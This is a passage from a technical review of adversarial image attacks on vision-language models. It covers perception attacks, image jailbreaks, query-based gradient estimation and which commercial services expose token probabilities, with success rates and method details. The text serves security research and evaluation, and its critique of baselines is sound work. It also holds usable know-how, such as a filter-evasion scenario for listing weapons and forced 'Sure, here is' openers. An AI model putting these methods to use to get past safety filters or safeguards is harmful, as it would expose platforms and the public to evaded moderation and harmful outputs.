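The choice of surrogates matters at least as much as the algorithm. PRAF-Attack and IAU-FOA both used three CLIP encoders plus InternVL3-1B and DINOv2, while FRA-Attack used only three CLIP encoders. When Yuan and colleagues reduced their set to a single encoder, success fell to 6% on GPT-5.4 and 23% on Claude. Using several surrogates therefore helps perception attacks a great deal, but Schaeffer and colleagues gained nothing by optimizing jailbreak images on eight unrelated models.

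Jia and colleagues also tested five newer commercial models in August 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. IAU-FOA succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, somewhat less than the 75.0% on the six commercial models in their main test. The strongest older attack in the comparison averaged only about 45% on the newer models, so an evaluation that relied on it would have greatly overstated how much safer they were.

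### How close the description has to be

A success at a threshold of 0.3 may mean only that the model mentions something related to the target. Yuan and colleagues scored the same FRA-Attack images at four thresholds, with these success rates in percent:

| Target model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 44.5 | 26.8 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4 | 50.8 | 32.5 | 4.0 |
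| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 76.8 | 58.5 | 12.1 |

GPT-5.4 looks easy to fool at the most lenient threshold and almost immune at the strictest, even though the images and the model's answers are the same. Two accurate descriptions of the same unaltered photograph can differ, so even a perfect attack would probably score well below 100% at the 0.9 threshold. The decline from 0.3 to 0.7 is more informative, and suggests that the attack often conveys the target's general subject but loses much of the detail.

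This also changes how M-Attack-V2's headline results compare with the other three attacks. When Yuan and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5.4, it succeeded 71.6% of the time at a threshold of 0.3 and 37.9% at 0.5. If the rate falls by the same proportion on GPT-6 Astra, the 53% from the 1,000-pair test would be roughly 28% at the other teams' threshold of 0.5. That is only an extrapolation from an older model, but it is a better comparison for the 60.8% and 67.2% on GPT-5.4 than the original 60%.

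Attacks that reproduce more of the target do better at strict thresholds. At a threshold of 0.8, PRAF-Attack still succeeded 17.7% of the time on GPT-5.4, compared with 5.5% for M-Attack-V2 in the same study. Attackers' control over details has therefore also been improving, from a low starting point.

### Closed models differ from one another

All the commercial models in these tests have secret weights, yet their resistance varies widely. On the same 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2 succeeded 52% of the time on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Grok 4.7. Secrecy can't explain this difference. Possible causes include the encoder, its training data and the way a service resizes pictures, but outsiders can't tell which matters most.

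Newer models aren't consistently safer. PRAF-Attack succeeded 92.5% of the time on GPT-4o but 60.8% on GPT-5.4, so OpenAI's models seem to have become harder to fool. Its success rate rose on Anthropic's models, from 69.2% on Claude 4.6 to 76.5% on Claude 4.7. M-Attack-V2's success rate rose more, from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, though Zhao and colleagues used different judge models for the two tests.

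Wang and colleagues built each PRAF-Attack image on their five surrogates and tested it on six open-weight models without using those models' weights. The average success rate was about 88%, compared with about 75% on six commercial models. Hidden weights can't explain the gap, because the attack didn't use either group's weights. The gap probably reflects differences in design and training, and the fact that one surrogate belongs to the same family as two of the open-weight targets.

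The most resistant of the 15 models that Yuan and colleagues tested was Google's Gemma 3 27B, which has open weights. FRA-Attack succeeded against it only 28% of the time. Even that rate is probably inflated, since the four oldest attacks scored 9% to 16% on Gemma but no more than 2% on any other model. A model can therefore resist transferred images without having closed weights, although this doesn't show whether it can resist white-box attacks.

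Extra reasoning hardly helps, because a model that reasons from misleading vectors has little correct information to recover with. With reasoning switched on, FRA-Attack's success rate rose from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4 and fell from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6. M-Attack-V2 succeeded 98% of the time on OpenAI's o3, a model that can zoom in on parts of a picture while it reasons. o3 sometimes flagged a suspicious area and inspected it more closely, but its final answer still followed the target.

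### What an attacker can do with a wrong description

The results are most worrying for systems that act on the gist of a picture. Suppose a marketplace uses a VLM to keep weapons off its site, and a seller alters a photograph of a handgun so that the model describes a vase of flowers. The seller only needs to change the main subject of the model's description, and human buyers will still see a handgun. These attacks do this often enough to make the plan realistic. However, the researchers asked the models for open-ended descriptions. A filter that prompts the model with "Does this picture show a weapon?" or combines several models might behave differently, so its operator would have to test it directly.

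The success rates above don't show how easily an attack can cause a small, precise error, such as making the model see the seller's cracked phone as the same phone with an intact screen. The standard scoring method can't measure this, because descriptions of a cracked phone and an intact one would share their main subject and might count as a match before any attack. The change might be easy because the two pictures already have similar vectors, or hard because it depends on a detail that the attack doesn't reliably convey.

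The attack also works on medical images, which look very unlike ordinary photographs. Zhao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so that closed models would describe unrelated everyday pictures instead, and succeeded 97% of the time on GPT-4o and 83% on Claude 3.7. But a doctor would immediately notice such a description. To commit insurance fraud, an attacker would have to make the model report a particular disease in a healthy lung, which is a much finer change.

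Text in images is also largely untested. Yuan and colleagues say that FRA-Attack isn't designed for text-heavy screenshots or line drawings, and they leave question answering and longer conversations to future work. The success rates for photographs therefore may not hold for someone trying to make a model read a $40 receipt total as $400. In four of the five studies, the pictures were only 224 pixels on each side, much smaller than a typical phone photograph. Larger uploads would go through resizing and compression, which could weaken an attack, although M-Attack-V2 kept most of its effect after JPEG compression in tests on older models.

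A wrong description also doesn't make the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, which takes an image jailbreak.

Attackers who only need the model to get the subject wrong can succeed more than 53% of the time, because they can often check an image before using it. Anyone with an account can send a candidate image to GPT-6 Astra and read the description. If each candidate had an independent 53% chance of working, the chance that at least one of three would work is about 90%. Candidates made from the same photograph probably aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower. The check also helps only if the victim's system uses the same model and processes images in the same way.

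## Tests on commercial models: images meant to make the model comply with harmful requests

Schaeffer and colleagues found that image jailbreaks almost never transfer between open models, but did not test closed ones. Since September 2025, several teams have tried to make images that transfer better, and some report that theirs jailbreak commercial models more than 40% of the time. The newer images do transfer between small open models. It is less clear whether they work on the latest closed models, because most of the studies didn't check how often the same request succeeds without the optimized image.

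That check matters because an image jailbreak comes with text. Many attackers reword the request or tell the model how to begin its answer, and models answer some harmful requests without any attack. The image's own contribution is the difference between two success rates:

$$\Delta_{\text{image}} = P(\text{success} \mid \text{text, optimized image}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{same text, ordinary image})$$

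Both rates need the same judge and the same number of attempts.

### Why earlier images failed to transfer

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* introduced an attack called UltraBreak in February 2026 and attributed poor transfer to the loss. A standard loss rewards one exact sequence of words, such as "Sure, here are some steps", although many other answers would also comply. Optimizing for that exact sequence produces pixel patterns that only the surrogate responds to. UltraBreak instead rewards answers close in meaning to the target. It also requires the image to keep working after small shifts, rotations and changes of size, and penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels.

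Under these constraints, the images developed patterns that resemble letters and simple shapes. The researchers think such patterns transfer because VLMs from many developers learn to read text in images. If so, UltraBreak succeeds partly the way a perception attack does, by using content that many models recognize.

Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *FORCE*, measured how fragile ordinary image jailbreaks are. They built one on LLaVA-1.5 and found that a very slight change to the model's weights made it fail. Another company's model differs far more. The researchers also blended the image's internal features with those of an ordinary photograph. In a late layer, the jailbreak still worked when 40% of the features came from the photograph, but in an earlier layer it worked only when less than 10% did. As the optimization continued, the image also came to depend more on fine pixel patterns,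 which carry little meaning.

The proposed remedy, FORCE, favours images that still work after small changes in the early layers, and it weakens fine patterns that have too much influence. FRA-Attack weakens fine patterns for the same reason in perception attacks.

*Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, April 2026) describes an attack on how models apply their safety training. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to weight each earlier token when it writes the next one. It gives a lot of weight to the opening tokens of a conversation, which contain any system instructions and the markers for who is speaking. The attack optimizes images to draw attention away from those tokens. On LLaVA-1.5, the opening tokens' share of attention fell from 34% to 6%, while the image's share rose from 9% to 81%. When the researchers artificially restored the lost attention in another model, Qwen-VL,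 the attack's success rate fell from 88% to 26%. This is good evidence that diverting attention helps the attack succeed on the model it targets, but it doesn't show that the same image will have the same effect on another model.

### Better transfer between small open models

UltraBreak built a single image on Qwen2-VL-7B and tested it on other open models. It also changed the text to ask for steps and tell the model to begin with a set phrase. It scored the answers with the HarmBench classifier, a public model that classifies whether an answer carries out the harmful request.

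On requests from AdvBench, the altered text alone succeeded 10% of the time on Qwen-VL, 0.4% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on GLM-4.1V. Adding the optimized image raised these rates to 72%, 36% and 30%, gains of 28 to 62 percentage points. On LLaVA-1.6, the text alone succeeded 91% of the time, which left little room for the image to raise the rate.

These results contradict any general claim that image jailbreaks don't transfer. GLM-4.1V comes from a different developer than the surrogate, and the HarmBench classifier is much stricter than a search for refusal phrases. Many of the answers would still have been of limited use to a criminal. The average score on StrongREJECT, which rates how specific and convincing a harmful answer is, was 0.27 out of 1 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.19 for GLM-4.1V, up from 0.02 for both without an attack.

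Attacks also generally transferred better when the team used a surrogate with 7 billion parameters instead of 2 billion, and worse as the target grew from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. This favours the developers of large closed models as long as attackers use small surrogates.

### UltraBreak and FORCE on closed models

The UltraBreak team left the most harmful requests out of its tests on commercial models, for ethical reasons and to avoid being blocked. This omission probably helps explain why the models answered so many requests without an attack. The table gives success rates in percent, again as judged by the HarmBench classifier.

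| Target | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.0 | 38.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5 | 24.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.0 | 20.0 |

The attack raised the average on the three small or older models from 20% to 32%. On the two stronger models, it made almost no difference or did worse than no attack.

Judging from the percentages, each test probably used about 50 requests. If so, the increase on GPT-5 is one extra success, and the difference has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. This makes a very large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one.

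The "no attack" column also isn't quite the right control, because UltraBreak changes the text as well as the image. On GLM-4.1V, with a different set of requests, the altered text lowered the success rate from 46% to 8%, and adding the image raised it to 66%. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, suspicious wording may also have lowered the success rate, and the image may have recovered some of the loss. Sending the altered text with a blank image would show whether this happened.

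Lin and colleagues gave the attacker many more chances, making up to 100 images per request on LLaVA-1.5-7B with a perturbation budget of 32. They counted a success if any image drew an answer that contained no stock refusal phrase and that the HarmBench classifier labeled harmful. Depending on the set of requests, FORCE succeeded on 1% to 3% of requests to GPT-5, against 0% to 1% for a standard attack with the same number of tries. FORCE reached 1% to 5% on Claude Sonnet 4, against 1% to 3% for the standard attack, and 6% to 19% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, against 4% to 16%.

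The researchers describe this as an average improvement of 70% on commercial models, but the absolute gain is at most three more successes per hundred requests. They report no rate for ordinary images, and random variation alone could produce a few successes in 100 tries. The highest rate on Gemini also came from a dataset whose pictures show harmful content even before optimization.

The example answers in the FORCE paper are mild. GPT-5 gave cautious dosing advice about cannabis edibles, and Claude described licensed methods of controlling pest birds and recommended alternatives. FORCE is therefore evidence that hidden weights still protected these models in 2025, even against an attacker with 100 tries.

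### The attention attack on older closed models

Li and colleagues report higher rates with images built on Qwen-VL at a budget of 32. The images succeeded 17.0% of the time on GPT-4o, 29.6% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 34.8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged over four sets of harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. All three models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times.

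Li and colleagues give no success rate for ordinary images on these models. An older image attack scored 10.0%, 5.9% and 11.6%, but the rate for ordinary images could be higher. In the UltraBreak team's tests on five closed models, the same older method scored below the no-attack rate on four and equalled it on the fifth.

The results are also inconsistent. The main text gives rates of 52.0%, 39.6% and 54.8% for the same three models. The lower figures are more credible because they match the averages of the individual results in the appendix. But those individual results also vary oddly, with a success rate on Gemini of 11.4% for one set of harmful requests and 58.7% for another.

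The images were also fragile. Light JPEG compression cut the attack's success rate on Qwen-VL, the model it was built on, from 92% to 6%. Shrinking the image by a tenth and enlarging it again cut the rate to 10%. Commercial services often resize or compress uploads, so it would be surprising if the patterns survived that processing and also worked on a model they weren't built on. Some of the successes on closed models may have come from requests that those models would have answered anyway.

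### The highest rates on recent models

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, report the strongest evidence against the original negative finding. They tested GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in September and October 2026, using images built on Qwen3-VL-8B. GPT-6 judged the attack successful 41.9% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Their method starts from two images that each jailbreak the surrogate. Images halfway between them often fail, but the researchers found that a curved path can connect the two through images that still work. In one test, all 21 images sampled along the curve succeeded, compared with 12 of 21 along a straight line. The attack then searches for a path whose images should also work on other models. Small classifiers guide the search by predicting whether another model would answer and whether its answer would be harmful.

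On GPT-5.6, the attack succeeded on 44% of requests about malware and 49% of those about physical harm, so its successes weren't limited to borderline topics such as financial advice. It also beat FigStep, which puts the harmful request in a picture as text, in all 13 categories. FigStep's success rate averaged 17.3% on GPT-5.6 and 19.7% on Gemini.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the two closed models complied with the plain requests or with an ordinary image. On three open models, they found that plain requests succeeded only 5% to 6% of the time. The UltraBreak team used the same benchmark, MM-SafetyBench, with other open models and a different judge, and measured success rates of 21% to 44% without an attack. The image probably accounts for most of GPT-5.6's 42% if that model behaves like the first group, but may account for very little if it behaves like the second. FigStep's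 rates can't substitute for the missing baseline, because an attack can do worse than a plain request. In the UltraBreak tests on LLaVA-1.6, FigStep succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 80% for plain requests.

It is also unclear whether this was a pure transfer attack. The classifiers learn from a particular model's responses to jailbreak images. If the researchers trained them on responses from GPT-5.6 and Gemini, the attack also relied on queries, which a developer could detect and limit. In the tests on open models, removing either classifier reduced transfer by 15 to 31 percentage points.

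In the study, FORCE images built on Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded 66% of the time on InternVL3.5-8B and 75% on Gemma 3 12B. In earlier tests by Lin and colleagues, FORCE images built on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded on only 3% to 28% of requests to Qwen2.5-VL, even with up to 100 tries. The later study may have used an easier benchmark or a more lenient judge, but its newer surrogate may also explain the difference, much as two extra surrogates strengthened M-Attack-V2.

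### How much of the success comes from the text

*Mosaic* (Lan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did test closed models with the optimized image removed. Its full attack combines a change to the text with an image optimized on three old open models (two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and a version of BLIP-2), with a budget of 32. The text change shuffles the words of the request, which can disrupt phrases that trigger a refusal while leaving the meaning recoverable. The attack also tells the model to begin its answer with "Sure, here is".

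GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5, and a rating of at least 4 counted as a success. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Version of the attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 69.7 | 70.7 | 67.0 |
| Without shuffled text | 54.9 | 55.3 | 51.9 |
| Without the optimized image | 44.8 | 42.9 | 40.4 |

Removing the optimized image lowered the success rate by 25 to 28 percentage points, while removing the text change lowered it by about 15. The optimized image therefore seems to help, but the attack still succeeds at least 60% as often without it. Quoting the 70% figure as the success rate of an image jailbreak considerably overstates the image's effect.

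Even the 25 to 28 points may overstate the effect of optimizing the image. Lan and colleagues checked the target's answers after every 20 optimization steps, over as many as ten rounds, and kept the most harmful result. If the version without image optimization got only one check per round, it had far fewer chances to succeed, and some of the difference would come from the extra attempts.

The judge also accepted some weak answers. In one example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked for steps to find a product with adult content. It listed items such as magazines and DVDs, and the judge rated the answer 5, the highest score. Many of the benchmark's pictures, including the one in this example, contain a key phrase from the harmful request even before optimization.

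*Mosaic* still provides some evidence that image attacks can transfer to commercial models when the attacker can check the answers. Its targets were an OpenAI model from 2024 and the smaller, cheaper models of two other companies, so the result may not hold for the strongest models. The result is also hard to reconcile with FORCE, which used one of the same surrogates and had almost no success against Claude Sonnet 4. The two attacks used different text, requests and judges, and nobody has tested them under the same conditions.

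### Images that carry readable text

*PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer closed models with 47,524 ready-made jailbreaks, which cover five kinds of attack. Only BAP uses gradients to optimize an image, and it also rewrites the text. In IDEATOR, another model devises a conversation with pictures. The other three mainly place harmful text inside images, for example in a flowchart or among distracting pictures.

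The researchers built the attacks using open models such as Qwen3-VL and GLM-4.6V, then tried 1,100 examples of each kind on every closed model. A public classifier judged the answers. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Attack | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAP (optimized image and rewritten text) | 15.9 | 49.1 | 7.9 | 43.6 | 38.7 | 38.4 |
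| IDEATOR (conversation with pictures) | 30.5 | 37.8 | 8.8 | 32.6 | 26.1 | 52.6 |
| MML (disguised text in an image) | 76.0 | 84.6 | 56.2 | 2.8 | 14.6 | 43.4 |
| FC Attack (flowchart) | 61.0 | 71.4 | 70.8 | 63.5 | 67.5 | 37.0 |
| CSDJ (text among distracting pictures) | 78.8 | 83.2 | 77.8 | 74.8 | 78.5 | 66.2 |

Gallivanone and colleagues did not test BAP's rewritten text without the optimized image, so it is unclear how much of BAP's success came from the image. Li and colleagues paired the optimized images released by BAP's developers with ordinary requests. The images succeeded 46% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 but less than 2% of the time on Qwen-VL, a small open model. The rewritten text may therefore account for much of BAP's success on GPT-5.5 and Claude. PHANTOM's images come from newer surrogates, though, and may transfer better.

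The judge's ratings are somewhat uncertain because recent models rarely give a fully harmful answer and more often include some harmful content in a longer, cautious reply. The researchers therefore advise treating the rates as relative. CSDJ's rate was at least 27 points higher than BAP's on every closed model. An attacker can get more harmful answers by putting readable text in a picture than by using an optimized image. Hiding the weights doesn't prevent this, because the attacker needs no gradients.

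### Weights, safety training and filters

A closed model may refuse a harmful request because the attacker couldn't compute gradients on it, because its safety training withstood the attack, or because a separate filter blocked the exchange. Outsiders can distinguish these causes only through indirect comparisons.

Open models provide the best evidence on whether hiding weights helps, because researchers usually run them without a company's filters. Zhang and colleagues' white-box attacks succeeded 84% to 98% of the time on Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B and Gemma 3 12B, so these models' safety training gave little protection against someone with the weights. But FORCE images optimized on LLaVA-1.5 succeeded on only 2% to 3% of AdvBench requests to Llama 3.2 Vision and Qwen2.5-VL. No filter explains those failures, so a weaker transfer attack can fail simply because the attacker can't compute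 gradients on the target. UltraBreak succeeded 36% of the time on Qwen2.5-VL, which suggests that this protection shrinks as attacks improve.

All closed models have hidden weights, so safety training and filters must explain much of the variation among them. BAP's success rate rose from 8% on Claude Opus 4.6 to 44% on Opus 4.7, while MML's fell from 56% to 3%. BAP succeeded 22% of the time on Gemma 4 26B, whose weights are public, which is a lower rate than on four of the six closed models. Gemma 3 had similarly resisted transferred perception attacks.

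Gallivanone and colleagues counted empty replies as failed attacks, but filters probably caused some of them. Claude Opus models returned empty replies most often and GPT models least often. The researchers don't report how many empty replies each attack received, so readers can't subtract the filters' effect from the success rates.

Filters also depend on the weights staying private, because someone who stole a model could run it without the filters. Its safety training would then be the only defense, and the results on small open models suggest it would often fail. No one outside OpenAI and Anthropic knows whether their much larger models would do better.

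Closed models therefore still seem to have substantial protection against image jailbreaks, probably more than against perception attacks, which succeed on GPT-6 Astra more than half the time. But it is no longer safe to assume that protection against jailbreaks is nearly complete. UltraBreak's near-zero effect on GPT-5 comes from a small test of a 2025 model, and the 42% on GPT-5.6 lacks a baseline. None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Sonnet 5.5.

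The surrogates may also have been too small to show what a well-funded attacker could do. Apart from *PHANTOM*, these studies built their images on models with no more than about 13 billion parameters, while anyone can now download VLMs with hundreds of billions. If the UltraBreak team is right that larger surrogates transfer better, the same algorithm could succeed with more computing power. A developer could test this by building UltraBreak images on the largest open-weight VLM available and sending them to its own model with the filters off, then sending the same text with a blank image for comparison.

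## Query experiments: attacking a model through its answers alone

An attacker can build images entirely on public surrogates without contacting the target. With an account, the attacker can also study the target directly by changing an image slightly, resending it and comparing the answers. With enough comparisons, the attacker can roughly estimate the gradient that closed weights hide. The number needed depends mainly on the size of the image and on whether the service reports token probabilities.

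### Estimating a gradient from pairs of queries

The attacker picks a random direction $u$, which is a list of changes with one entry for each pixel value. They send two copies of the image $x$, one moved slightly along $u$ and the other moved equally far the opposite way, and compare the losses:

$$\hat g = \frac{L(x+\lambda u) - L(x-\lambda u)}{2\lambda}\,u$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\lambda$ sets the size of the test change, and $\hat g$ is the estimated gradient. The fraction measures how steeply the loss rises along $u$. Multiplying it by $u$ turns that one number into an estimate for every pixel.

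Suppose an image has only two grey pixels and its loss is 5.00. Raising the first pixel by 1 would add 0.03 to the loss and raising the second by 1 would add 0.01, but the attacker doesn't know this. With $\lambda = 1$, two pairs of queries give:

| Direction $u$ | Loss at $x+u$ | Loss at $x-u$ | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | 5.04 | 4.96 | (0.04, 0.04) |
| (+1, −1) | 5.02 | 4.98 | (0.02, −0.02) |

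The average of the two estimates is (0.03, 0.01), which is exactly right. The estimate in the bottom row has the wrong sign for the second pixel because the first pixel's larger effect outweighed it.

### Why noise and cost grow with the image

In a real image, every pixel's estimate picks up interference from all the others. When each entry of $u$ is +1 or −1 at random, the estimate for pixel value $i$ is

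$$\hat g_i = g_i + \sum_{j \neq i} u_i u_j\, g_j$$

The first term is the true gradient. The sum is noise, which averages to zero over many random directions but can be very large for any one of them. If all $d$ pixel values affect the loss about equally, the noise is typically $\sqrt{d-1}$ times as large as the true gradient.

A colour image 224 pixels on each side has 150,528 values, so the noise is about 388 times the signal. Averaging over $N$ pairs of queries divides the noise by $\sqrt{N}$, so reducing it to the size of the signal would take about 150,000 pairs, or 300,000 queries, for a single gradient. Someone with the weights can compute the exact gradient by running the model forwards and backwards once.

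Attackers can use fewer queries because they don't need an accurate gradient. They can take many poor steps, as long as they lower the loss on average. They can also estimate fewer values at a time, for example by changing one part of the image or by using only smooth patterns.

### Results on open models treated as closed

In *Zer0-Jack* (2024, published at a conference in March 2026), Chen, Wang and Wei split a 224-pixel image into 49 square patches, then estimated the gradient for one patch and updated it before moving on to the next. Because each patch has only 3,072 values, the noise falls from about 388 times the signal to about 55 times. Larger patches made the attack less successful, which is consistent with the noise formula.

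The attack optimized the image to make the model more likely to begin its answer with "Sure, here it is", so it needs token probabilities. The researchers had the weights of their target models but used only those probabilities. They paired each of 100 harmful requests with a random photograph and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Target, with 7 billion parameters | Unaltered photograph | White-box attack | Zer0-Jack |
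|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 11 | 93 | 95 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 1 | 91 | 90 |
| INF-MLLM1 | 1 | 86 | 88 |

Hiding the weights gave these models no measurable protection once the attacker could read token probabilities. In the transfer experiments of Schaeffer and colleagues, by contrast, image jailbreaks almost never worked on another model. The white-box attack in the table wasn't the strongest possible, though, because a version that updated one patch at a time, as Zer0-Jack does, did better than Zer0-Jack.

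Zer0-Jack needed 55 iterations on average, but the paper doesn't give the number of queries. If an iteration updates one patch, the total is 110 queries. If it updates all 49 patches, as the published algorithm suggests, the total is 5,390.

The open models also accepted images with fractional pixel values, while ordinary image files store whole numbers from 0 to 255. Zer0-Jack's best test changes were so small that saving the two images as ordinary files would remove almost all the difference between them. An attacker limited to such files would have to make larger test changes, which could affect the attack's success. On MiniGPT-4, the success rate ranged from 11% to 95% depending on the size of the test change.

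Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, introduced ZO-SPSA, which estimates the gradient for the whole image at once. The method divides by the random changes instead of multiplying by them, so a change close to zero can produce an enormous value. These values do little harm because the attack uses only the sign of each estimate.

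Researchers optimized an image on 66 harmful requests, with no perturbation budget, and tested it on 100 others. By their reading of the answers, it succeeded 83% of the time on InstructBLIP, 73% on LLaVA and 60% on MiniGPT-4. In a separate test with a perturbation budget of 16, the attack raised LLaVA's rate on requests about violence and crime from 15% to 63%. The rate on requests about harming humanity stayed at 44%.

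ZO-SPSA needed many queries. The paper reports 50,000 forward passes in one place and 50,000 iterations in another. Each iteration compares two losses, so 50,000 iterations would take at least 100,000 passes. A white-box attack reached similar results in 5,000 iterations. More queries didn't reliably improve the attack. In one version, about 50% of the model's continuations were toxic after 30,000 iterations, but only 35% were after 40,000.

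Guan and colleagues say that ZO-SPSA relies only on inputs and outputs, but its loss is the probability the model assigns to harmful sentences chosen in advance. A service that reports probabilities only for the words it generates doesn't provide that number. The attack would therefore be hard to run on most commercial services, even those that return some token probabilities.

Multiple-choice questions make the attacker's task easier, because the answer can be a single letter. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization*, a 2026 study, used models' scores for possible next tokens to attack two sizes of MedGemma, Google's open-weight medical model, and a small Qwen3-VL model. The attack searched mainly among smooth patterns, which left fewer values to estimate. It changed more than 40% of initially correct answers to questions about X-rays, tissue samples,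 heart traces and other medical images.

The study concludes that restricting access to the weights isn't enough to make medical models robust. That conclusion holds if a hospital's system exposes next-token scores, as the researchers assumed. The 40% may also partly reflect how hard the questions were, since a model that barely preferred the right option could switch after almost any change to the image. Random changes of the same size would be a useful baseline.

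Attacks can be much less effective when the attacker has few queries. *PDA* (2026), a paper on a defence for VLMs, found that models generally stayed more accurate under transfer attacks and limited-query attacks than under strong white-box attacks.

### Tests on live commercial models

Chen and colleagues also ran Zer0-Jack on GPT-4o. OpenAI's interface listed only the 20 most probable tokens at each position, which might not include "Sure", but the researchers got the probabilities they needed through another feature. They added a text prompt from earlier work on text jailbreaks, because the attack would otherwise have taken far more iterations.

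The text prompt alone succeeded 30% of the time. Adding an ordinary image lowered the rate to 18%, while adding an optimized image raised it to 69%. The optimized image added 51 percentage points over the ordinary one, about twice as much as the image in *Mosaic* added on the same model. This comparison with *Mosaic* is rough because the two studies used different text, requests and judges.

In a separate test, Chen and colleagues built images on MiniGPT-4 and sent them to an OpenAI model without optimizing them further. They succeeded 51.8% of the time, compared with 40.5% for unaltered images. The 11-point gain suggests that querying the target directly helps a great deal, although this test used different requests and no added prompt. The target may also have been a smaller model, since the paper calls it GPT-4o in the main text and GPT-4o mini in the appendix. About three-quarters of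 the successes involved milder topics, such as political lobbying and financial advice.

*Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes HardPatch, an attack that needs only the model's text answers. It blacks out each of 49 image patches in turn and measures how much the answer changes, which shows where the model is most sensitive. It then fills up to four of those patches with noise, tries random variations, and favours the ones that bring the answer closer to a chosen text.

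The chosen text in the main experiments was the word "Unknown". On open models, the answers' similarity to it rose from between 0.37 and 0.52 to between 0.80 and 0.88. Blacking out patches without adding optimized noise scored only about 0.46, so the noise pattern mattered. The average similarity was 0.76 on GPT-4V and 0.77 on Claude 3.5, both below the 0.8 that the researchers required for success. These results show that text answers can guide an attack on a commercial model, but not that the attack usually succeeds. Making a model say "Unknown" is also a much more modest goal than making it report an intact phone screen.

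Ai and colleagues say that an attack typically takes 100 to 300 queries, but their stated settings allow up to 80,049. Ranking the patches takes 49 queries, and optimization then tests 200 random variations in each of 100 steps, for up to four patches. Ranking and a single step together take 249 queries, so an attack within the reported range could complete at most one step.

### Which services still return token probabilities

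An attacker who can see token probabilities needs far fewer queries. Two are enough to show that altering an image has raised the chance of an answer starting with "Sure" from 0.001% to 0.002%. Without the probabilities, the attacker would have to collect roughly a million answers to each version of the image and count how many start with "Sure".

Withholding token probabilities protects less against query-based perception attacks than against query-based jailbreaks. A model usually refuses in much the same words each time, but its description of a picture can change gradually, from "a dog on grass" to "an animal near a vehicle" and then to "a bus". HardPatch uses these shifts in wording as its signal.

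Several major services have restricted these probabilities, at least for their newer models:

| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently available with reasoning switched off |
| Claude, through its OpenAI-compatible interface | Not available |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | Not available, according to users |

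The OpenAI rows follow from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, which tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities unless reasoning is off. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't turn reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Terra can, and OpenAI recommends it for visual reasoning and operating software from screenshots. The guidance makes no exception for image inputs, so one of OpenAI's main models for visual work may still return the probabilities that Zer0-Jack needs. Support has been inconsistent in practice, and developers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* describe errors when they asked some earlier models for several alternative tokens.

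Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese version of a guide to using OpenAI's software with Claude, lists the field for token probabilities as always empty. Chen and colleagues also reported that Anthropic's service didn't return them in 2024.

Google once promoted logprobs in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, which explains how customers of Vertex AI, its cloud platform, could request up to 20 alternatives for each token. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one user reports that the feature suddenly stopped working for Gemini 3 and 3.1, and another says it then stopped for Gemini 2.5 as well. But *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. In an older thread, *Get logprobs at output token level*, a user reached a daily limit after three requests, which would stop Zer0-Jack almost immediately.

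These restrictions make it much harder to repeat the GPT-4o experiment on the strongest current models. But they are a fragile defence, because a company can restore the feature for customers who want it, without considering image attacks.

### Training a copy from a service's answers

An attacker can also train a substitute model on the target's answers and compute exact gradients on the substitute. Papernot and colleagues introduced this approach in 2016, in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Khaled, Nicolescu and Gohring de Magalhães (2022) describe the steps in *Careful What You Wish For*. The attacker asks the target to label a small set of images, trains a substitute on the labels, uses its gradients to create new images near the boundaries between categories, and has the target label those too. The attacker then builds optimized images on the substitute and sends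 them to the target. In Papernot and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, services from MetaMind, Amazon and Google misclassified 84%, 96% and 89% of the optimized images, respectively.

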